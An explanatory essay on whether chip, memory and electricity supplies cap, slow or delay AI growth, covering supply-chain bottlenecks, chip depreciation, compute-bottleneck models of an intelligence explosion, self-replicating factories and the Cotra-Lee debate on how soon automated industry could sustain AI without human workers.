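A billion coding-agent tasks a day would require about three million B200-class accelerators and 6 gigawatts of power. Somebody would have to make the chips, put them in buildings and connect the buildings to the grid. People who claim that such supplies limit AI's growth may be predicting a ceiling, slower growth or only a delay.

### A ceiling, a slower rate or a delay

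The effect of a limit on AI growth depends on whether it delays growth, slows it permanently or caps it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 1,000-fold in just under six years. If a shortage stopped all growth for two years and then ended, the same increase would take just under eight years. If growth slowed permanently to 50% a year, it would take 17 years. If capacity could never exceed 100 times today's level, the increase would never happen.

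The idea of a ceiling is the hardest of these to defend with present figures. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calculated that the largest training run of 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts if growth continued at its usual pace. American power stations produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. The difficulty is getting that much power to one company's computers by a particular date.

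### From quartz to a powered building

Making an accelerator takes two grades of quartz. Ordinary quartz supplies the silicon, and manufacturers melt that silicon in crucibles made of much purer quartz, because a less pure crucible would contaminate it. Most of the purest quartz comes from Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, had to stop work after Hurricane Helene in September 2024. They restarted within weeks, before chip makers ran short.

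Manufacturers draw a large crystal out of molten silicon and slice it into wafers. In a chip factory, lithography machines project patterns of light onto each wafer, and chemicals etch the patterns into it, layer after layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light. The only company that sells machines that print with it is the Dutch firm ASML, which gets the machines' mirrors from a single German supplier, Zeiss. TSMC uses these machines to make the processors for most leading accelerators.

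The processor needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips joined by vertical connections. Three companies make nearly all of it. The largest, SK Hynix, has about 57% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory on a slab of silicon that links them. TSMC does most of this packaging too. The finished accelerators go into servers, and the servers go into a building with cooling, transformers and a grid connection.

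The stage with the least capacity limits output. If there is enough packaging for five million accelerators a year but enough memory for only three million, the industry can make only three million, and another packaging plant wouldn't raise that number. The table shows how long it takes to expand each stage. The times for memory come from Tom's Hardware, and those for packaging and electricity come from Epoch AI's study.

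| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | Several years |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, Zeiss | Three to four years under ASML's 2022 plan |
| Processors | TSMC | Over three years for its first fab in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Under two years for a packaging and testing plant, four to five for more wafers |
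| Packaging | TSMC | About a year to double capacity in 2024 |
| Gas or solar power plant | Many builders, few makers of large turbines | Under two years, if the equipment is available |
| Transformers | Several manufacturers | Up to two years for delivery |
| Grid connection | Utilities | About five years in American queues |
| Transmission line | Utilities | About ten years |

### How the stock of chips grows

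Chips go out of service as well as into it. If *S* is the number in use, *P* the number made during a year and *R* the number retired, then

*S*(next year) = *S* + *P* − *R*.

Suppose factories make the same number every year and each chip works for *L* years. The stock grows until the oldest batch retires, and after that each new batch only replaces an old one. The stock therefore levels off at

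*S* = *P* × *L*.

If factories make 10 million chips a year and each chip lasts three years, the number in use reaches 30 million in the third year and stays there. If each chip lasts six years, the number keeps growing until the sixth year and levels off at 60 million. Doubling the life of the chips eventually has the same effect on the number in use as doubling the number of factories.

Service life matters much less while output is growing fast. Suppose output starts at 10 million and doubles every year, so that it reaches 320 million in the sixth year. If chips last three years, the stock in that year is

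80 + 160 + 320 = 560 million.

If the chips last six years, the total is 630 million, only 12.5% more, because so few of the chips are old. Chip lifespan would matter if a shortage stopped output from growing.

Computing capacity could grow even if the number of chips stayed constant, because newer chips do more. If chips' energy efficiency kept rising by 28% a year, Epoch AI's figure for 2010 to 2024, a fixed supply of electricity would support about 3.4 times as much computing after five years.

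### How long an AI chip lasts

Companies have to state a service life in their accounts, because they spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life raises reported profit, although the company has spent the same money.

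Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle now assume that servers last five or six years, up from three or four, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta extended that of most of its servers to five and a half. Meta's change reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to company accounts cited in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026).

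In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of depreciating their chips over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. A critic cited by Fortune (2025) went further and put the chips' true economic life at one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips every year. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years, based on how long the chips have proved useful.

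Cooper doesn't think the longer equipment lives are unreasonable. Companies have different plans for the same equipment, and a company that overestimates how long it will use the equipment has to report the loss later. Amazon, for example, took charges of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early.

The market for old chips provides evidence from outside the accounts, but it changed direction within a year. In November 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that rents for Nvidia's 2020 and 2022 chips had slumped as shortages eased. In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that even an H100, a chip from 2022, was worth more than a year earlier because computing was scarce. Meta owns many H100s, so he has an incentive to value them highly. Rajgopal warns that few used AI chips are sold and that their prices swing with shortages and gluts. He adds that an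 old chip may still work without having earned back the money invested in it.

How long a chip stays in service depends on what is scarce. When new chips are hard to get, owners keep old ones running, which partly offsets the shortage. Advisor Perspectives suggests that a lack of electricity instead leads owners to replace chips sooner. The owner of a building with no spare power could get about 60% more computing by replacing working H100s with more efficient B200s.

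### The shortages of late 2026

Memory is in short supply. In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that the supply of wafers was more than 20% below demand and that adding more would take at least four to five years. In August SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that the shortage would last until the end of 2030. 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reports that he saw no sign of a coming glut.

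SK hynix sells memory and benefits when customers expect a long shortage, so its forecasts are not neutral. Its contracts are better evidence. By October, long-term agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Customers would be unlikely to commit so far ahead if they expected plenty of cheap memory soon. The contracts are weaker evidence about 2029 and 2030.

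The shortage has spread to ordinary computers because manufacturers have moved production from standard memory to HBM. The research firm Gartner, cited by Tom's Hardware, forecast that the combined price of memory and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of 2026 and that shipments of personal computers would fall by 10.4%. War can also disrupt supplies. In *SK Hynix boss says the memory chip shortage is going to last*, Maruccia mentions a drone strike on a plant in Qatar that supplies helium, which chip makers use for cooling.

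Companies are also waiting for buildings with power. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the quarter to September instead of the $50.7 billion it had forecast, because some of its partners did not deliver data-centre capacity on time. Microsoft still opened 24 data centres that quarter, and it has cut the time from receiving equipment to using it by about 20% in its largest regions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

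Large technology companies are still increasing their investment, but their earnings no longer cover all of it. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet invested $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Their total for the year may reach $740 billion. After investment, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together had $36.4 billion left over in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026.

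Spending can't grow like this for long. The quarterly figure rose 83% in a year, and four more years at that rate would bring annual spending to

$740 billion × 1.83⁴ ≈ $8,300 billion,

or about a quarter of the present output of the American economy. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success by then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth. Developers once only had to rent some chips, but the next increases in scale require new data centres and fabs, which take much longer to plan and build. Investors may also prefer to pay for a tenfold increase and see the results before they commit to the next one. Both arguments predict slower growth without setting a ceiling.

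### What has changed since Epoch's study

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each possible constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run possible in 2030 (operations) |
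|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The estimate of 6 gigawatts started from Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. The study expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes divide the power needed by 24:

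27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts.

Epoch AI's best guess was that the best-resourced American company could gather about 8 gigawatts of power across several sites. It calculated that such a training run would need almost 20 million chips equivalent to an H100. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to produce about 100 million. Epoch AI concluded that the run was probably feasible, and that electricity would become the limit first and chip production second.

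Memory is the limit that has most clearly tightened since then. The study cited forecasts that HBM would grow by 45–60% a year and noted that much of the recent growth came from production lines that had made ordinary memory. Manufacturers can't keep converting those lines without causing a shortage of ordinary memory, which has now happened.

The evidence on electricity is more mixed. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, later forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, a range that includes the earlier estimate. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes a similar April 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. Power was again the hardest of these to supply. But the 2024 study had assumed that developers could build gas plants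 in under two years. By 2025, buyers faced waits of several years for large gas turbines, most of which come from three companies.

Data movement inside the data centre may also become a constraint sooner than the study suggested. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that it could make training runs less efficient beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of the size that Epoch AI thought feasible. The problem might disappear if developers could process much larger batches of text at each step.

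### Doing more with the same chips

One reply to the resource claim is that better software can take the place of more chips. Researchers measure this by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as models need less training compute to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two years the same chips could train a model that would previously have needed nine times as many.

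Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process of making a model. In December 2025 the AI researcher Aaron Scher estimated that the compute needed to match an existing model might fall as much as 60-fold in a year. These figures partly measure different things. A developer trying to match an existing model can learn from that model's outputs, but a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from. The lower estimates are therefore the safer guide to whether software could keep the best models improving during a chip shortage.

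Models have become more efficient to run as well as to train. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the number of chips would have been a poor guide to how much work agents could do.

### Prices and new supply

Shortages also raise prices, and high prices attract supply. The quickest way to increase the supply for AI is to divert production from other uses. Memory makers have already shifted production from memory for phones and personal computers to HBM, and there is more room to do this with processors. Epoch AI estimated that the two million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. If TSMC devoted all of its most advanced capacity to accelerators until 2030, about ten times as much compute would be possible as in the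 study's main projection.

*The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion for SK Hynix, which gives it both the money and a reason to expand. The company does not expect to complete its new HBM packaging and testing plant until the end of 2027, and Samsung and Micron plan to open memory plants in 2028. If demand grew slowly enough for these plants to catch up, the shortage would only delay AI growth. But manufacturers lose money if they build too much, and memory has gone through many gluts, so they may prefer to expand cautiously.

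Time is a bigger obstacle than price to supplying AI with electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while enough H100 chips to use that kilowatt cost about $17,000. AI companies can afford power stations, but paying more doesn't guarantee permission for a transmission line. Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, though a gas plant still needs turbines and a pipeline.

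### Whether fixed compute would stop software progress

Suppose AI systems could do everything that human AI researchers do, but the number of chips stayed the same. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more automated researchers, which could then find still better algorithms. Some people expect this loop to produce an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps getting faster. Others reply that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

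Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the disagreement with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. They write the speed of progress in algorithms as

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* × *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*.

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the compute available for research and *L* is research labour, whether human or artificial. The number *θ* sets the overall speed, *φ* describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones, and *λ* is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time may duplicate one another's work. The function *F* combines compute and labour into research effort:

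*F*(*K*, *L*) = [*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The share *γ* sets the weight of compute (*K*), and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour (*L*) replaces compute. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*). The effect of *σ* can be seen by holding *K* at 1 and *γ* at one half while labour grows.

| Research labour | Effort if *σ* = 0.5 | Effort if *σ* = 1 | Effort if *σ* = 2 |
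|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |

If *σ* is 0.5, adding researchers without adding chips can never more than double research effort. If *σ* is 2, a thousand times as many researchers produce 266 times the effort on the same chips, perhaps because they choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion in each case. If *σ* is above 1, *φ* + *λ* must exceed 1. If *σ* equals 1, *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* must exceed 1. If *σ* is below 1, *φ* alone must exceed 1. With *φ* = 0.4, *λ* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.5, for example, an explosion would happen only if *σ* were above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider *φ* > 1 implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

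They estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. In the baseline model they did, which gave an estimate of 2.58 for *σ*.

The other version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models. It therefore replaces *K* in the formula with research compute divided by the compute used for training, which represents how many such experiments researchers can run. Chips became cheaper over the period, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive because models grew so fast. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, which makes no sense in the model but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would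 mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Being wrong by the same factor every year would not distort the results, but an error that changed over time could distort both. They warn that the version with near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of such experiments never changed. They also counted all employees because they could not separate researchers from other staff.

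Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over research tasks from people, but deliberately omits the possibility that a lack of compute for training or experiments could stop an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and instead try to measure the strength of the whole loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

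Their calculation multiplies three numbers. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. When efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points. The remaining number, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point. Progress speeds up without any more people or chips if

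1 × 6.5 × *u* > 1,

so each point has to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive, after a period in which scores had risen by 16 points. Spread evenly, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. But an average over the whole period could hide a much larger effect from the latest models. The researchers expect the effect to keep growing and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They suggest testing the bottleneck more directly by having laboratories randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they could work with twice the staff, twice the compute,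 or both.

Even a good supply of new algorithms might not help much without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for pretraining improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so some of the gains appeared only because compute was growing. In an extreme version, a model's capability might be

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

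where *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 10, *C* is 100. Improving the algorithms until *A* is 1,000 leaves *C* at 100, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of them. Doubling the compute as well raises it to 400. If real algorithms behaved like this, a long chip shortage would stop software progress too, and efficiency gains could not make up for the missing chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If the chips stopped coming, they would have a reason to look for different ones.

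## Whether machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without people

People mine the quartz, run the chip factories and repair the servers behind today's AI. Some argue that AI will continue to depend on people for this work. Others expect that a sufficiently automated industry could do all of it without them and build more of its own machines. Nobody has built such an industry, but mathematicians and engineers have studied self-reproducing machines since the 1940s.

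### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

According to an old argument, no machine can copy itself, because it would need a description of itself to build the copy. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on.

In the late 1940s von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description in two ways. His machine has four parts:

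- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which makes the other two act in the right order;
- a tape with a description of the constructor, copier and controller.

The constructor reads the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller gives the duplicate to the new machine and switches it on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies it instead of building it from instructions. Cells use their genes in the same two ways. Ribosomes follow copies of the genes to make proteins, while enzymes duplicate the DNA whatever its sequence. Von Neumann worked out his design before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

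NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes von Neumann's physical version of a self-reproducing machine, which is surrounded by spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one its tape specifies, and throws it back if not. Von Neumann described this version only informally, but he gave a rigorous proof for a version on a grid, where each cell can be in any of 29 states.

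The proof shows that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but not where the parts come from. NASA illustrates the problem with a robot that only has to insert a fuse to complete another robot. Inserting the fuse counts as self-reproduction only in a trivial sense, since somebody else has done nearly all the work.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recount how NASA became interested in such machines. In 1979 a working group compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, each starting with 100 tons of machinery. A factory that made only solar cells would take 6,000 years, while one that first made more factories would take less than 20.

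In the summer of 1980, a NASA team designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). Robots would strip-mine lunar soil and melt some of it into paving. One section of the factory would extract chemical elements from the soil, a second would make parts from them, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply the power.

Freitas and Zachary assumed that a 100-ton "seed" factory could make another 100 tons of its components each year, after a year of setting up. If every factory built its own copy, after ten years there would be 2⁹ = 512 factories, which could make about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary's figure is about a million tons, because they assumed that all the existing factories could work together on the next one. Two factories would finish a third in six months, and a thousand could build another in less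 than nine hours. Working together shortens the doubling time from a year to about eight months, but only if transport and coordination never cause delays. Freitas and Zachary called their numbers crude estimates.

The team proposed to reach this goal in three stages. A robot would first assemble another robot from large components, such as finished circuit boards and limb joints. It would then learn to assemble those components from chips, motors, bearings and gears. Finally, it would build the machines that make these smaller parts. NASA's leadership changed in 1981, and the new leaders did not fund the plan. Wyder and colleagues' robots, which attached ready-made links to themselves under an operator's control, are still at about the first stage.

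### Supply closure

Supply closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a manufacturing system can produce for itself. If that share is *c* by mass, each imported tonne supports

1 / (1 − *c*)

tonnes of output. At 90% closure this is 10 tonnes, at 96% it is 25, and at 99% it is 100. Freitas and Zachary cite studies which concluded that factories in space could reach 90–96%, although those factories were not meant to replicate. Engineers sometimes call the remainder "vitamin parts", because a body also needs small amounts of substances it can't make. Likely examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

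Closure by mass is a poor measure of whether a system could make computers. The processor in an H100 is a piece of silicon about eight square centimetres in area and less than a millimetre thick. It weighs under two grams, so a million of them weigh less than two tonnes. An industry that made everything else in its data centres, robots and power stations could reach well over 99% closure by mass and still stop growing as soon as chip deliveries ended.

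For this reason, *Are self replicating machines feasible* puts the requirement at nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information. Information closure means that the system directs all of its own processes. A lunar factory controlled from Earth would lack it, even if the factory made all its own parts. Capable AI might provide information closure, a distant prospect in 1980, but it would still need machines that could make the parts.

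The last few per cent are hard to close because every machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average *r* kinds that the factory doesn't yet have. Those new kinds require others in turn, so the total is

1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, the factory ends up with 2,000 kinds of part, and if *r* is 0.99, it ends up with 100,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. A large industry has an advantage because it already makes most of the parts a new machine would need.

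A self-reproducing factory must also make enough of each part, and quickly enough. Suppose an element makes up 1% of the factory's mass but only 0.1% of the soil. Even with perfect extraction, the factory has to process ten kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new factory it builds.

Freitas and Zachary point out that the world's industry as a whole can make every kind of machine it uses. But billions of people work in it, and Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

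### Self-sufficient AI

AI would reach Cotra's milestone of self-sufficiency when a population of AI systems could keep copying itself if every human died. The systems could rely on any number of mines, chip factories, power stations and robots, so the milestone doesn't require a compact factory.

At first, AI systems might run more copies of themselves on existing chips by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would need more chips and power, and new sources of material when old ones ran out. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps prepare for rare events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

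Cotra thinks a population of machines that can maintain and reproduce itself without people is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as they can, because doing so would make production cheaper and faster. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

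When Cotra and Lee debated the forecast in June 2026, Lee, whose median is fifty years, gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, from self-repair to managing spare parts. He concludes that acquiring all of them could take more than a century at the current level of technology, though much less with human help. This estimate supports Lee less than it first seems to, because it is not an expert forecast. Yamakawa drew up the list partly by asking ChatGPT, and his difficulty ratings came from language models. The list is still useful as a set of questions.

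### Hands, repairs and the number of robots

Lee and Cotra disagree about whether humanoids mainly need better hands or better control software. Lee is most doubtful about tasks that require exactly the right force, such as picking something up without crushing it.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives some evidence for Cotra's view. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built structures underwater and performed surgery through machines. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. So a simple hand can do a lot of skilled work if it is controlled well, though this doesn't show that it can do every job in a chip factory, or do each one fast enough. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after engineers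 had given other machines bigger knobs.

He is at least as worried about durability. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades, and Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that needs repairs after a few days. The effect on a population of robots depends on how much work each repair takes. Suppose a robot works 168 hours between breakdowns, which is a week without stopping, and repairing it takes 40 hours of robot labour, including the work of making the new part. Repairs then use up

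40 / 168 ≈ 24%

of all the work the robots do. If each repair took 168 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else, however many there were. Frequent breakdowns are therefore tolerable if repairs are easy. Lee accepts that robots which broke down weekly would do if AI needed only a thousand of them, but he thinks it would need far more.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate growth once good robots existed and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts, though he still worried about repairs. He expects 10 to 20 years between the first robot with human abilities and a stock of 100 million to a billion. Steady doubling gives a similar estimate. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, the total would reach about 10 million after ten years, then pass 100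 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th. Cotra's forecast therefore fits this growth rate only if today's humanoids count as the start of the series and about 10 million robots are enough. Otherwise, production would have to grow faster or AI would need another kind of machine.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, learned from experience and never written down. For example, a machine may need particular settings, and only a few engineers in Taiwan may know what goes wrong without them.

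Cotra replies that companies would profit from automating these jobs, so they would train AI on them while the experts were still there. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could work out much of the rest by reading, experimenting and learning from its mistakes.

Cotra's first reply depends on whether companies have an incentive to record tacit knowledge. Lee doubted that replacing a factory's staff would make its existing machines run much faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, answered that the shortage of trained staff also makes it hard to build new factories in America. Lee accepted that new factories would be profitable, and wondered whether the main obstacle to building them was transferring tacit knowledge. If it is, companies have a strong reason to record that knowledge, which makes Cotra's reply more plausible for chips. The reply is less persuasive for an obscure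 supplier of a chemical or valve, because automating that work would earn little. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such jobs without special training for each.

### Scattered tasks and other routes

Many of the remaining tasks are also in widely scattered places. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee therefore expects machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs while people continue to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot fixed to the factory floor. Employing a person for the last 1% will often be cheaper than building a robot that can do everything.

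This is a good argument about what companies will choose to do, but it doesn't show that the last 1% is impossible to automate. Companies were already planning factories without workers in the early 1980s. Freitas and Zachary describe a Fujitsu Fanuc factory in Japan where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention", though the company still expected to need 100 supervisory staff.

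Cotra also doesn't think AI has to rely on humanoid robots. Very capable systems might direct laboratory research and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria show that microscopic self-reproducing machines are physically possible. But nobody knows how to design one that could make computer chips or take their place, so this possibility makes the forecast more uncertain without supporting any particular date.

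Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees, though neither has an actual count. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain, record which tasks people and robots do at each stage, and track the number of people needed over time. A fall from tens of millions to a few thousand would be strong evidence that she was right, even if the number never reached zero. Lee would look at how many humanoids manufacturers make, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but factories still used few humanoids, he would conclude that people remained hard to replace.

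### How fast a robot-built industry could grow

An industry that no longer needed human workers could grow much faster than today's economy, because it could manufacture its own labour. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast it could grow, assuming that AI can already do all human cognitive work, including controlling robots, at a competitive price.

Binder starts from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, aluminium smelters buy electricity and ore, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. Binder replaces human labour with robots and chips, which the economy must then also produce. He uses von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow when it uses its output to make more of its own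 inputs, and estimates that physical output could double about once a year.

That figure assumes the economy spends nothing on consumption. To see how consumption slows growth, imagine a set of machines that can make a complete copy of itself in a year. If half of its output goes to people, it grows by only 50% a year, and doubling takes

ln 2 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 years,

or between 20 and 21 months. Binder's full calculation gives 20 months. Including construction delays, he still finds a doubling time well under two years if everything is reinvested. If the economy avoided fossil fuels, the figure would be closer to two years. The start would be slower still, since few robots or robot-making machines exist today, and he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time.

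Other estimates suggest faster growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and earns twice its price every year. If the owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots would double in about four months. The return would fall as robots became common, because they would compete for the same work. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling times of a week. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, then machines to replicate by themselves, and eventually manufacturing to place individual atoms.

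| Estimate | Main assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, all output reinvested | American production methods of 2017 | About 1 year |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | The same methods | 20 months |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | Today's costs for clean energy | Nearly 2 years |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Robots earn twice their price each year | Months |
| Davidson and MacAskill | Much more advanced technology | As little as a week |

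The fastest estimates rely partly on biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that duckweed can double its mass in under two days and that one species of bacterium can do so in less than ten minutes. These organisms show that fast self-reproduction is possible, but they only make more of themselves from simple nutrients, while a robot industry would have to make steel, motors and chips.

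Binder's estimate has the firmest basis because it uses production methods that already work. But its tables record averages for whole industries, which can hide a shortage of a single machine, such as ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly affect growth, but a higher price doesn't shorten the time needed to expand ASML's production.

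He also considers what happens if people still have to do one task in 20. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. The arithmetic is the same as for 95% supply closure. But the 20-fold figure assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task required the tacit knowledge of a few thousand engineers, millions of former drivers and clerks could not quickly take it over.

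*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a much slower transition. In its numerical example, the economy automates a cognitive task after 11.5 years and a physical task after 92. The gap arises because an hour of the physical task takes ten million times as much compute, and compute grows by only about 22% a year. The growth rate matters a great deal here. If compute instead grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the gap would be

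ln(10⁷) / ln(3.3) ≈ 13.5 years.

The example also begins with less compute per year than a single B200 could provide in two months. It shows how a large difference in difficulty could delay robots, but it doesn't support a delay of 80 years.

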